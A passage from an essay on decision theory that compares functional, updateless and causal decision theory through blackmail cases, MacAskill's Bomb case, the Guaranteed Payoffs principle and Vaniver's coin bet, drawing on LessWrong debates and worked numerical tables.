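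Suppose the blackmailer who errs once in ten million cases considers ten million refusers and ten million payers. He threatens about one refuser, who loses $1,000,000, and nearly all the payers, who lose almost $10,000,000 between them. On average, a refuser loses 10 cents and a payer loses $1. But the one refuser who is threatened could end the threat by paying $1, and she accepts ruin instead. James and Schwarz could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether she should pay.

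James proposed settling such disagreements by writing thought experiments as tests, like the unit tests that programmers run on their code. Each test is a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a decision theory passes if its strategy gets the highest possible score. He claimed that FDT passes every test and other theories don't. Schwarz replied that FDT is still only a sketch, whereas CDT and EDT have precise formulations, and that somebody has to decide what counts as passing. He thinks FDT fails all the tests in his post.

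If the blackmailer's error rate is one in ten million, a program that simulates the blackmail case from the forecast onward gives refusing an average score of minus 10 cents and paying minus $1. A program that starts when the threat arrives gives refusing minus $1,000,000 and paying minus $1. James is right that writing the case as code forces its author to specify how the blackmailer errs, but the author must also choose where the program starts, and here that choice determines which theory passes.

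Schwarz's referee report makes a related complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though FDT evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. But refusing looks good under FDT because it probably leads to a history in which nobody makes a threat, so the agent never refuses anything. Trivially, if she refused, she would refuse, so this can't be a calculation of what would happen if she did. The calculation also conflicts with one of the starting conditions of Joyce's theorem, on which Yudkowsky and Soares rely. Schwarz recommended that they drop all claims about what would happen if the agent acted, and describe FDT as supposing only that the theory has a certain output. That fixes the description, but it also makes it clearer that the victim is giving up her reputation for the sake of a situation she isn't in.

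### A victim who may be hypothetical

The LessWrong user dxu defended this way of choosing in the site's open thread for January 2019, and a reader later quoted the comment under Schwarz's post. Dxu thought that outcomes could depend on things that never happen, such as a person's reaction to a threat that nobody makes. Because Schwarz doesn't specify why the blackmailer made this threat, dxu argued that the victim might be real or might be a hypothetical version of herself, depending on what she chooses. If she pays, she is almost certainly real, but if she refuses, she is very likely a counterfactual version in a world that is extremely improbable or even inconsistent.

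Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but he found no argument in the comment that it was relevant to rational choice.

If dxu meant the claim literally, this answer seems decisive. A person who opens a threatening letter can hardly doubt that someone is reading it, even if she suspects a hoax. Dxu's better point is that the blackmailer forecasts her response by modelling the same reasoning she goes through once the threat arrives. That is a good reason to expect his forecast to match her decision, but it doesn't show that she should care about the forecast now that he has acted on it.

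Another version of the reply assumes that the blackmailer makes predictions by running a conscious simulation, so a victim can't be sure she isn't in the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog rejects this for the same reasons as in the case of the sleepers.

Even if the simulation is conscious and cares about the real victim, this reply doesn't reproduce FDT's advice. A victim who follows CDT and cares only about what happens to the real person will do whatever she expects the other version of herself to do, and her choice won't switch at the error rate where FDT's advice does. If she expects the other version to pay, she thinks she is about equally likely to be the simulation or the real victim. Refusing would save the real person about $1 if she is the simulation, but cost the real person $999,999 if she isn't. So she pays, however reliable the blackmailer is. If she expects the other version to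 refuse, real threats are rare and she is nearly certain that she is the simulation. Paying would then bring a threat on a real person who would refuse it and be ruined, so she refuses, even with an error rate of 1 per cent, at which an FDT agent would pay.

### One error in a googol

Omnizoid, who also writes as Bentham's Bulldog, describes a blackmailer who even more reliably picks people who would give in. He threatens one person each year, and the chance that he picks someone who wouldn't give in is one in a googol, a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. He demands $1 and threatens to tell the whole world the victim's most embarrassing secrets. Omnizoid thinks it is crazy to refuse.

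Heighn assumes that the blackmailer runs the victim's decision procedure and misjudges one victim in a googol, and puts the cost of exposure at $1,000,000. On average, paying then costs almost exactly $1, while refusing costs a tiny fraction of a cent. Heighn concludes that FDT is right to recommend refusing. Omnizoid could object that the threat has already been made. Heighn answers that the victim's decision first occurs in the blackmailer's head, when he predicts it, and that if she refuses there, he will almost certainly leave her alone.

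Omnizoid wrote in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that nearly all of Heighn's replies rest on a single error, the failure to distinguish a disposition worth having from an act worth choosing. Omnizoid later drew the same distinction in the case of the sleepers. Heighn denies that the two differ in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*.

Heighn also noticed that omnizoid's description is ambiguous. Omnizoid specified a tiny probability that a person who receives a threat is a refuser, but this could be because the blackmailer avoids refusers or because he threatens everyone and hardly anyone refuses. Heighn accepts that FDT recommends paying in the second case. But for FDT to recommend paying $1 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000, there would have to be fewer than one refuser for every 10<sup>94</sup> payers, which requires an absurdly large population. With any realistic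 number of refusers, FDT recommends refusing, which is the counterexample omnizoid wanted.

A commenter on Heighn's post thought that cases like this rely on people's inability to comprehend very large numbers. If a predictor is that reliable, a victim who seems to have seen it make an error should suspect that somebody has told her something false. Suppose that before any threat arrived, she thought there was a one in a thousand chance that this blackmailer threatens everyone. FDT then recommends paying any demand below about $1,000. Few people could honestly put that chance below one in a million, so a real FDT agent who received a demand for $1 would almost certainly pay it. But as another commenter replied, the case is hypothetical, so its author can stipulate that the victim has no such doubts.

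*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* objects to Schwarz's $1 demand for a different reason. When one payoff is much larger than the other, fear or expedience tempts people to take the safe option, which obscures the intuition the example is meant to isolate. This may well explain some of the reaction. But if the demand rises to $99,000 and exposure costs $100,000, a refuser who receives a threat still loses $1,000 more than she needs to. Many people would find her refusal easier to admire in this case, perhaps because they would enjoy seeing the blackmailer get nothing.

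### Pride and revenge

Schwarz agrees that situations like Donald's are common and were common during human evolution, and he asks whether evolution should therefore have favoured people who make the supposedly irrational choice. He thinks evolution could have got the same result by changing what people want. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit to her, he should refuse according to CDT. Blackmailers rarely bother vengeful CDT agents, just as they rarely bother FDT agents. To build an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would have it follow CDT and care what happens to others. He refers readers to Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn for fuller accounts of the idea.

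Suppose that submitting to blackmail would hurt Donald's pride as much as losing a sum *π*. Paying a demand *d* then costs him *d* + *π*, so if exposure would cost him *H*, he refuses any demand above *H* − *π*. To refuse a demand for $1 when exposure would cost him $1,000,000, he has to value his pride at more than $999,999. That much pride protects him from blackmailers who can recognise it. But he also refuses blackmailers who threaten everyone, and so loses $1,000,000 through exposure, whereas an FDT agent would pay them $1.

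A CDT agent would do better with less pride. An FDT agent refuses any demand above *rH*, where *H* is the harm from exposure and *r* is a refuser's chance of being threatened divided by a payer's. If *r* is one-hundredth and exposure would cost $100,000, she refuses demands above $1,000. A CDT agent does the same if his pride is worth $99,000 to him, but if exposure would cost $1,000,000, his pride has to be worth $990,000. So he needs a desire for revenge that grows with the harm he would suffer, not a fixed amount of pride. The desire also has to be weaker where blackmailers are less careful about whom they threaten. Human anger does grow with the size of an injury, so evolution may have roughly produced this scaling, but the desire would still have to adjust from one environment to the next.

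James objected that this approach gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. An engineer who adds a new desire whenever a theory gives bad advice no longer has a standard for judging theories. James thought that adding desires this way would also mean giving up hope of a provably correct artificial general intelligence. He saw no need for it, since FDT handles the original goals.

The objection is fair if Schwarz's proposal is meant to solve the original problem. A Donald who cares only about money and his good name has different desires from the proud Donald, and under CDT the first Donald should still pay. But Schwarz agrees that he should pay. His proposal is about which agents prosper, and for that purpose an engineer or natural selection may adjust desires as freely as decision rules.

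It works less well when somebody else sets the agent's goals. A woman who hires an agent to protect her savings does not want one that would sacrifice them for the pleasure of punishing a blackmailer. She might accept one that refused because agents that refuse lose less on average, since that reason at least concerns her savings. But once a threat had arrived, she too might wish she had hired an agent that would pay.

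### Whose policy comes first

All these calculations assume that the blackmailer adjusts his behaviour to the victim's, but she might instead have to adjust hers to his. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that many puzzles about predictors are games between two players, and that this explains why theories like FDT can look irrational in rare cases.

The post distinguishes a straight predictor, which forecasts what will actually happen and doesn't visibly change the situation in response, from a counterfactual predictor, which forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box has a straight predictor. A blackmailer is a counterfactual predictor, because if he expects a refusal he makes no threat and never finds out whether he was right. The post argues that one can always describe a counterfactual predictor as another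 player who chooses the best response to his forecast.

The post compares this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Responders often reject very unequal offers, although accepting would leave them richer, so proposers learn to offer more. The post's example of extortion is a ransomware attack, in which an extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it takes a large loss, but the extortionist has also wasted his work and attracted bad publicity and the police. He therefore leaves alone any company that he expects to refuse. The post builds this example from MacAskill's case of the box with a bomb in it, adding only what the extortionist loses when a company refuses. Once in a trillion trillion times he makes a mistake, and a company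 that follows FDT loses its data. The post accepts that loss because the policy of refusing nearly always keeps extortionists away.

But the extortionist can have a policy too. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a blackmailer who demands $100 and incurs a small cost by making the threat. Suppose the threat costs him $5, exposure would cost the victim $100,000, and his forecasts are perfect.

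| Blackmailer's policy | The victim would pay | The victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten everyone | She loses $100, he gains $95 | She loses $100,000, he loses $5 |
| Threaten only those who would pay | She loses $100, he gains $95 | Neither gains or loses |

If the victim is set on refusing, the blackmailer's best policy is to threaten only those who would pay. If he is set on threatening everyone, her best policy is to pay. Both outcomes are stable, since neither player can do better by changing policy alone. She prefers the first and he prefers the second, so each wants the other to be the one who adapts. A blackmailer could even use the defenders' argument for FDT. He could threaten a known refuser, lose $5, and explain that blackmailers who do this get paid more often.

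FDT does not determine whether the blackmailer or the victim has to give in. Applying it requires a graph of what depends on what, and whoever draws the graph has to decide whether the blackmailer's policy depends on the victim's. In Schwarz's description it does, because the blackmailer predicts how the victim will react. If she instead believed that he would threaten her however she was disposed to react, then according to FDT she should pay.

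The blackmailer's costs, which the ransomware example relies on, do little to justify the usual assumption in the case of Schwarz's $1 demand. A threat that brings in $1 is worth making only if it costs less than $1. So if a refusal does the blackmailer no further harm, skipping a refuser saves him less than $1. He would do better to threaten everyone than to spend much on forecasts that are accurate to one in a million.

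Stormy is in a different position because a refusal exposes her. Suppose that equal numbers of people would pay and refuse, and that being exposed would cost her $2,000,000. To break even on demands of $1, she can threaten at most one refuser for every two million payers. Donald would lose $1,000,000, so FDT tells him to refuse if she threatens fewer than one refuser for every million payers, as she must to break even. If being exposed would cost her only $10,000, she could break even while threatening one refuser for every ten thousand payers. Refusing would then cost Donald about $100 on average, so an FDT agent in his place would pay the $1. The size of the demand doesn't affect this comparison. With equal numbers of payers and refusers, unless a blackmailer has more to lose from a refusal than her victim does, she can break even without being selective enough for FDT to recommend refusing,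 and in most blackmail the victim probably has more to lose.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* seems inconsistent about extortion. When others try to extort something from its pragmatic agent by reasoning about predictions, the agent stops relying on the match between its choice and their forecast and falls back on CDT. But CDT recommends paying once a ransom note has arrived, so a company that followed this rule would lose the protection that a policy of refusing is supposed to provide. The rule may be meant only for extortionists who exploit the agent's interest in such matches, but then the post doesn't explain how the agent would distinguish them from the ransomware gang.

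*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and then refusing blackmail out of loyalty to one's past self. If a person makes this commitment before any blackmailer is paying attention, later blackmailers can take it into account. A commitment or a change of decision theory comes too late to influence the blackmailer's forecast of her response if she makes it after the forecast. A victim who first hears of FDT after the letter arrives should therefore pay, even according to FDT, unless the blackmailer foresaw that she would adopt it.

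## Taking a known loss: Guaranteed Payoffs and the Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT is Bomb. Unlike a blackmail victim who refuses to pay, the agent in Bomb has nobody to punish or impress. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses the case to argue that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any plausible decision theory should obey.

Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent should take the act with the highest utility if she is certain which situation she is in and how much utility each act would bring her. He thinks people need a theory of expected utility only when they are uncertain, because otherwise they can simply compare the outcomes.

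In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to find out which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and put nothing there if she expected the agent to take Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10<sup>24</sup>) cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put a bomb in Left.

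The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows she will never meet anyone else or face another choice that somebody has predicted. So taking Left can't help her build a reputation, keep a promise or influence a later prediction.

CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100. FDT tells her to take Left, because if her decision function had output "Left", the simulation would have done the same and the predictor would have left the box empty. MacAskill finds this much more implausible than the worst advice CDT or EDT gives.

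### The argument and the objection about certainty

The argument has three premises about the agent, followed by a claim about FDT:

1. An agent who is certain what each act would bring should take the act with the highest utility.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that taking Left would kill her and that taking Right would cost her $100.
3. She would much rather lose $100 than die, so she should take Right.
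4. FDT tells her to take Left, so FDT is wrong.

Defenders agree that dying is worse than losing $100, but they have disputed the rest of the argument. Most of them reject Guaranteed Payoffs. Some argue that the agent can't be certain what would happen to her if she took Left, because she might be the simulation. A few deny that FDT recommends Left at all, given how MacAskill wrote the case.

MacAskill anticipates an objection. Many philosophers think that a rational agent never gives a claim about the world a probability of exactly 1. If they are right, the principle never applies. He answers that this depends on what counts as evidence, since an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence. He adds that a very similar principle could require only near certainty.

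The agent in Bomb needs very little confidence that the bomb works to justify taking Right. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her. If she goes by what she has seen, she should pay the $100 whenever she thinks the chance that the bomb works is more than one in 10,000. She could be 99 per cent sure that it was a fake and still have an excellent reason to take Right.

However, a principle for uncertain agents has to require them to use the probabilities they have after looking into the boxes, and FDT's defenders already deny that they should. MacAskill's original version is more useful to him because a reader with no opinion about how to handle evidence may still find it obvious.

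Demski objected that complete certainty would include certainty about one's own choice. The principle doesn't require that, since an agent can know what would follow from each act without knowing which act she will choose. He also pointed out that Bomb depends on uncertainty at an earlier stage. If the predictor could never be wrong, it would be logically impossible for an agent to see a bomb in Left and still take Left, so MacAskill has to give the predictor some chance of error, however small.

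### A life against $100

Let *V* be the value of the agent's life in dollars, and assume for now that the predictor forecast how she would respond to seeing the bomb. If her decision function outputs "Left", the predictor wrongly plants a bomb with probability 10<sup>−24</sup>, so her expected loss is *V* × 10<sup>−24</sup>. If it outputs "Right", she almost certainly pays $100, so Left is the better policy unless her life is worth more than $10<sup>26</sup>. But once she has seen the bomb, Left costs her *V* and Right costs her $100.

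| Value of her life | Left as a policy | Right as a policy | Left after seeing the bomb | Right after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $10<sup>−18</sup> | $100 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| $1,000,000,000 | $10<sup>−15</sup> | $100 | $1,000,000,000 | $100 |
| $10<sup>26</sup> | $100 | $100 | $10<sup>26</sup> | $100 |
| $10<sup>28</sup> | $10,000 | $100 | $10<sup>28</sup> | $100 |

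The calculation is the same as in the blackmail case, with death in place of exposure and the fee in place of the demand. MacAskill makes the predictor far more accurate than the case requires. If the agent's life is worth $1,000,000 and the predictor errs once in 20,000 cases, Left is the better policy because it costs $50 on average, less than the fee.

In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn uses the same value for a life and treats the case as an argument for FDT, since taking Left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes Vaniver, the commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that criticising the agent who takes Left is like calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it, when boarding was a good choice given what they knew.

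That would be a fair defence of someone who irrevocably chose Left before the predictor filled the boxes. But the agent in Bomb has already seen the bomb and can still take Right. She is more like a passenger who sees an engine on fire while the plane is at the gate with its doors open. Anyone who defends her taking Left has to argue that she should still go by the odds from before she looked, as Demski does when he judges policies by the prior.

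### Paying the driver

The most common reply to Guaranteed Payoffs is that it also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's desert case, because once the agent is safe in the city, paying can only cost her $1,000. It requires her to take both transparent boxes too. Some commenters on MacAskill's essay concluded that an agent who obeys it can't make credible promises, at least when the promise itself would be her only reason to keep it.

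A critic can accept all of this. MacAskill suggests what he calls global causal decision theory, which applies CDT to characters, dispositions and rules as well as to acts. He says it can treat Parfit's case like a prisoner's dilemma, where the right act may be to defect even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. On this view, the agent in the city should not pay, but she should want to be someone who would. If she does pay, she acts irrationally because of a disposition that was rational to have.

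The critic then has to say that people who think it is rational to pay the driver are mistaken, unless the agent is so grateful, or so dislikes breaking her word, that paying gives her the highest utility. In Bomb, the agent is the last person in the universe and owes the dead predictor nothing, so neither feeling gives her a reason to take Left.

Demski replied that MacAskill's view should also apply to the outputs of an algorithm. By that standard, the best output for someone's algorithm when it encounters the bomb is "Left". MacAskill must therefore say that the best algorithm for this situation leads to the wrong act. That isn't contradictory, but an agent can't choose between following the best algorithm and performing the best act just by knowing that both can be assessed, so MacAskill needs a separate reason to give priority to acts.

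Heighn says that taking Left is analogous to paying the driver and just as rational. But an agent who pays in the city is alive because the driver correctly foresaw that she would pay. An agent who sees the bomb and takes Left gained nothing from her willingness to do so, because the predictor misjudged her. Someone might reasonably think that the first agent should pay because her disposition benefited her, and that the second need not take Left because hers did not. That person would reject both Guaranteed Payoffs and FDT.

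Other commenters gave more examples of what the principle forbids. In one, an innocent suspect knows she will do best by denying the crime. But if she is honest and always denies a crime when she can, her silence on any other occasion amounts to a confession. To be able to keep a secret, she must sometimes stay silent when the truth would help her. CDT can also recommend silence if she expects more questions later. Her silence conflicts with the principle only if she stays silent for the sake of a guilty version of herself who doesn't exist.

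Another example was nuclear deterrence. If a government obeys Guaranteed Payoffs, it won't retaliate once an enemy has destroyed its country, because by then retaliation would achieve nothing. An enemy who knows this has less reason to hold back. But the example doesn't clearly help FDT, because many people who think the threat is worth making would still find it monstrous to carry out after it had failed.

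### Vaniver's coin bet

Vaniver's own counterexample to the principle is more useful, because the stakes are small and nobody has made a promise or done anyone a favour. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't, but neither side can force the other to pay. The predictor will pay her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. Nothing else in her life depends on the bet. She calls heads, and the coin lands tails.

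The agent is certain that paying will cost her $1 and that refusing will cost her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to refuse. But a perfect predictor never pays an agent who obeys the principle, so she makes nothing from the bet. An agent who would pay wins $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time, for an average gain of $0.50.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If he is right with probability *a*, the policy of paying is worth *a* − 0.5 dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 1 − *a* dollars. The policy of paying is better if he is right more than three-quarters of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy, it is worth $0.49, and the policy of refusing is worth $0.01.

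Vaniver describes paying as cooperation between different possible versions of the agent, in which the loser pays $1 so that the winner can receive $2. The one who pays gets nothing back, as in Bomb, so the bet is a better comparison to Bomb than Parfit's driver is. Someone who would pay the dollar can't object to taking Left merely because the agent gains nothing from it.

A critic can agree that it was good to be disposed to pay, and that the agent should have committed to paying before the toss if she could, but still deny that this gives her a reason to hand over the dollar after seeing tails. The bet shows that following the principle costs money, but not that the winner's $2 should matter to the loser. Vaniver concedes that defenders must justify counting everything connected to a choice, not just its effects, and that their case so far has been less compelling than it should be.

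### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill says that the predictor ran a simulation, but not what the simulated agent saw. This matters because FDT chooses an output for one particular input, and the agent's response to seeing a bomb affects the prediction only if the predictor considered that response. Wei Dai, who first described UDT, distinguished two possibilities in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

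Suppose the simulated agent sees no bomb in Left and takes it because it is free. If the real agent then finds a bomb there, the predictor has made an error, which happens only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The prediction did not depend on what the agent does when she sees a bomb, so UDT tells her to take Right, and on this reading FDT's defenders and critics agree that she should.

If the simulated agent does see a bomb in Left, her response to it determines whether the predictor plants a real one. UDT then recommends Left, and MacAskill's counterexample requires this reading of the case.

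A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT posted on LessWrong in August 2025, examined a further difficulty caused by the note. The agent might find no note, a note announcing a prediction of Left, or a note announcing a prediction of Right. With two choices in each situation, she has eight policies to compare instead of two. One policy is to do the opposite of any prediction she reads. If she follows it and the predictor leaves a note truthfully reporting its prediction, her choice will make that prediction false.

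The commenter inferred that a predictor this accurate about every possible agent can leave truthful notes only about once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases. The agent then usually chooses without a note, and her response to a note hardly affects the prediction. Under FDT, she should take Left if there is no note. If a note announces a bomb, she should take Right unless she has extraordinarily strong evidence that such notes are false.

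MacAskill could avoid this problem by specifying that the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the bomb and the note. If the agent would take Left, the predictor leaves that box empty and doesn't write the note, so the agent can't contradict the note. The transparent boxes problem works the same way, since its predictor considers only how the agent would respond to two full boxes.

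| What the predictor forecasts | FDT's advice to an agent who sees the bomb |
|---|---|
| Her choice when she sees no bomb in Left | Right |
| Her actual choice, when truthful notes are extremely rare | Right |
| Her choice on seeing the bomb and the note, found by simulating her | Left |
| Her choice on seeing the bomb and the note, found by studying her brain | Left |

As in the case of the near-perfect blackmailer, a real person who saw the bomb should suspect that someone had misinformed her about the predictor. If her life is worth $1,000,000, FDT recommends Right as long as, before seeing the bomb, she thought there was more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the predictor plants a bomb regardless of the forecast. MacAskill has to stipulate that she has no such doubt.

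### Whether she could be the simulation

The August 2025 defence disputes MacAskill's claim that an FDT agent takes Left fully knowing that she will burn. It compares Bomb with a case called Identical Rooms. An agent wakes in a white room with no memory of how she got there. Someone tossed a fair coin to decide which of two identical-looking rooms to put her in. She may take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so she should take it.

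*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that whether she should take the box if the coin landed tails is the wrong question, because she can't tell how it landed. It argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake about Bomb. The simulated agent sees everything relevant that the real agent sees, so neither can know which she is. If she is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty.

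This is a good reply to the case as MacAskill wrote it. An agent who might be a simulation isn't certain that taking Left would kill her, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her. But the case is easy to repair if the predictor works out the agent's choice by analysing her brain, as a commenter on the post suggested. The agent then has no particular reason to think she is a simulation, but FDT still recommends taking Left. So uncertainty about whether she is real can't be the general reason for FDT's advice, and another commenter confirmed that the theory doesn't require agents to consider whether they are simulations.

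Some defenders of FDT don't accept its recommendation in every version of the case. One commenter on MacAskill's essay, who also thought the hitchhiker case refuted Guaranteed Payoffs, would take Left if the predictor had used a simulation but Right if she hadn't. Others might say that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, so even the predictor who studies brains creates someone the agent might be. That would restore the agent's uncertainty about whether they are the model, but it depends on a disputed claim about consciousness.

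Commenters on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* disagreed about whether the situation is real. One thought the two sides were reading different problems. Most readers assume that the events in a thought experiment are happening, but in discussions of UDT, a policy includes responses to situations that will never arise, and the agent's choice can determine whether the described situation is one of them. Another commenter couldn't see what the thought experiment was about if its events weren't real, and thought that anything happening to an agent must be real. The first commenter replied that one can work out how an algorithm would respond to seeing a bomb even if it never sees one. That is true, and the predictor does this. But the question of what the agent should do after really seeing a bomb is still clear, and under FDT the answer is Left.

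### Caring only about oneself

The comparison with Identical Rooms also obscures a difference in who benefits. The agent in the white room keeps the $10,000 herself, whereas if the agent in Bomb is the simulation, taking Left saves somebody else $100.

Wei Dai thinks this gives some people a sound argument for taking Right. Suppose the simulated agent sees the bomb, and that an agent who sees it cares only about herself, whether she is simulated or real. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. So she has a reason to take Right and no reason to take Left.

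This argument requires the agent to care about whoever she turns out to be. Dai calls such values indexical, because they depend on whom the word "I" refers to. If she is selfish in the ordinary sense, and cares about the real woman's life and money whether or not she is that woman, the earlier calculation still favours Left. UDT can't represent indexical values, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking which individual in a history is the agent. It can give some copies of an agent more weight than others, but the weights can't change with what she observes.

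Dai thinks people plausibly have indexical values, so the argument is a problem for UDT as a theory for humans. He sees less of a problem for artificial intelligence, because it doesn't seem to make sense to build a system with such values. This is a considerable concession from the person who proposed UDT, since the agent in MacAskill's story appears to be human.

Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would bind herself to Left before opening her eyes if she could. On this view, taking Right only shows that she failed to make a useful commitment. Dai answered that taking Right is rational for her, given her values and the fact that she made no commitment. He didn't know how to refute someone who reasoned like this without showing that her values were mistaken.

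The commenter agreed, but suggested that after seeing the bomb she could start following UDT with a new utility function that counted only copies who had also seen a bomb without having committed themselves. UDT would then recommend Right. Dai said that this change would replace her indexical values with a different and perhaps alien kind of selfishness, and that she might want to think for a long time before agreeing to it. He also doubted that people could make such a change binding without technology for modifying themselves.

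Dai's argument doesn't cover the version in which the predictor studies the agent's brain, because there the agent knows that she is the real person and that no copy of her will benefit. UDT still recommends Left, because it counts the other ways the world could have gone. So indexical values may explain some people's reaction to the original case, but someone who objects to Left in this version needn't be selfish. She may think that savings in histories that didn't happen can't make up for a death in the actual one.

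### A fine instead of a bomb

One commenter on MacAskill's essay thought the tiny probability in Bomb misled people for reasons unrelated to FDT. The commenter imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning whoever presses it to death, and predicted that most people wouldn't press it. Yet if a life is worth $1,000,000, the risk costs only $10<sup>−18</sup>, and people take far greater risks when they drive to a shop to save money. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less reliable.

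Let *e* be the predictor's error rate. An agent who takes Left when she sees the fine loses $1,000 × *e* on average. An agent who takes Right when she sees the fine pays $100, unless the predictor wrongly expects her to take Left, in which case Left is empty and she can take it for free. Her average loss is therefore $100 × (1 − *e*). FDT recommends Left if *e* is below 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent.

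| Error rate | Left as a policy | Right as a policy | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | $1 | $99.90 | Left |
| 1 per cent | $10 | $99 | Left |
| 5 per cent | $50 | $95 | Left |
| 10 per cent | $100 | $90 | Right |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 people who would take Left lose $100,000 in total, because about 100 of them face a fine, while 10,000 who would take Right lose $990,000. These figures make the policy of taking Left look sensible without requiring readers to imagine burning to death or a probability of one in a trillion trillion.

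The counterexample still works after this change. Each of the 100 people who see the fine could pay $100, but FDT tells her to pay $1,000. That is a $900 mistake by MacAskill's standard, close to the $1,000 that an FDT agent leaves behind in the transparent boxes. Readers who accept FDT's advice about the boxes will probably accept its advice here too.

The comparison with the button also misses part of MacAskill's objection. Someone who refuses to press the button may be giving too much weight to a tiny risk, but an agent who has seen the bomb and refuses to take Left is avoiding a death she is certain would follow. A bias about small probabilities could explain why people dislike the policy of taking Left, but not why they think the agent should take Right after the improbable event has happened.

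### Bomb*

In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rewrote the case because the original was confusing and left too much open. In the new version, Bomb*, the agent is again the last person in the universe, and a long-dead predictor named Omega has filled two boxes. The Right box now contains a glitter bomb, which won't hurt her but will take her several hours to clean up. Both boxes are transparent, and she can see a live bomb in the Left one.

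Omega predicted what she would do in exactly this situation, with a bomb visible in Left, and errs once in a trillion trillion cases. If he had expected her to take Left, he would have put no bomb there. The new version doesn't mention a note or a simulation, which rules out readings where FDT recommends Right because the predictor considered some other situation. It also removes defenders' easiest reason for saying that the agent might be a simulation. The post agrees with MacAskill that FDT recommends taking Left and burning.

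The post describes Bomb* as a version of the transparent boxes problem designed to be as counterintuitive as possible. An FDT agent who sees two full boxes and takes only B does what the predictor expected, but one who sees the bomb and takes Left does what Omega was almost certain she wouldn't do. The post tries to make this choice easier to understand by presenting it as loyalty to a commitment, and has the agent weep and hesitate for over an hour before choosing.

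At one point the agent wonders whether death might be worse than any amount of cleaning. If she valued her life this way, she wouldn't accept even a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of dying to save any finite number of hours, and under FDT she should set off the glitter bomb. But she would also have to refuse every other tiny risk of death that she could avoid by giving up time. For readers who feel this way about death, the post recommends imagining a less terrible outcome. Any loss will work if it is clearly worse than an afternoon of cleaning but less than 10<sup>24</sup> times as bad.

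## Judging a choice before or after the facts are known

An agent who sees the bomb and takes Left follows a policy that loses almost nothing on average. Critics judge her by what she knows when she chooses, and think she makes a terrible mistake. Abram Demski, in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, judges her by the probabilities that held before she looked. By his standard, a choice is optimal if it belongs to the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior that defines the problem.

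UDT applies this standard directly. Demski interprets the claim that FDT does better than its rivals as meaning that FDT recommends what UDT would recommend. This is the most general defence of FDT, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent might be a simulation or on how anyone defines a fair problem.

### The gambler who has lost

Demski compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then complains that the bet no longer looks rational, though it was still a good one. In Bomb, anyone who would take Left has the same odds, so Demski thinks seeing the bomb is no more a reason to reject Left than seeing the losing dice is a reason to call the bet irrational. FDT weights the outcome in which the agent burns at one in a trillion trillion, the probability given in MacAskill's own description.

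But ordinary gambling can't settle the question, because gamblers put their money down before they see the result and, unlike the agent in Bomb, have no choice left afterward. A closer match would be a gambler who sees that she has lost and can still take back her stake. If she owes the casino nothing and nobody will ever find out, many people would tell her to take it back. Demski could reply that a casino able to foresee this would have refused her bet, and she would have missed an almost certain win. That would give the example the same structure as Vaniver's coin bet, where the loser must decide whether to hand over a dollar that nobody can collect.

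### A small decision tree

Game theorists draw a problem that unfolds in stages as a branching tree. A strategy assigns a choice to every point where the player might have to move. UDT picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff measured from the start of the tree. Game theorists often also require the strategy to be best from each later point, considered separately. Demski describes UDT as what remains when one drops this requirement.

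Vaniver's bet makes a small tree if the predictor is perfect:

- The coin lands heads (probability one half). The predictor models how the agent would respond to tails.
  - The modelled agent pays, so the real agent receives $2.
  - The modelled agent refuses, so the real agent receives nothing.
- The coin lands tails (probability one half). The agent sees tails.
  - She pays and loses $1.
  - She refuses and loses nothing.

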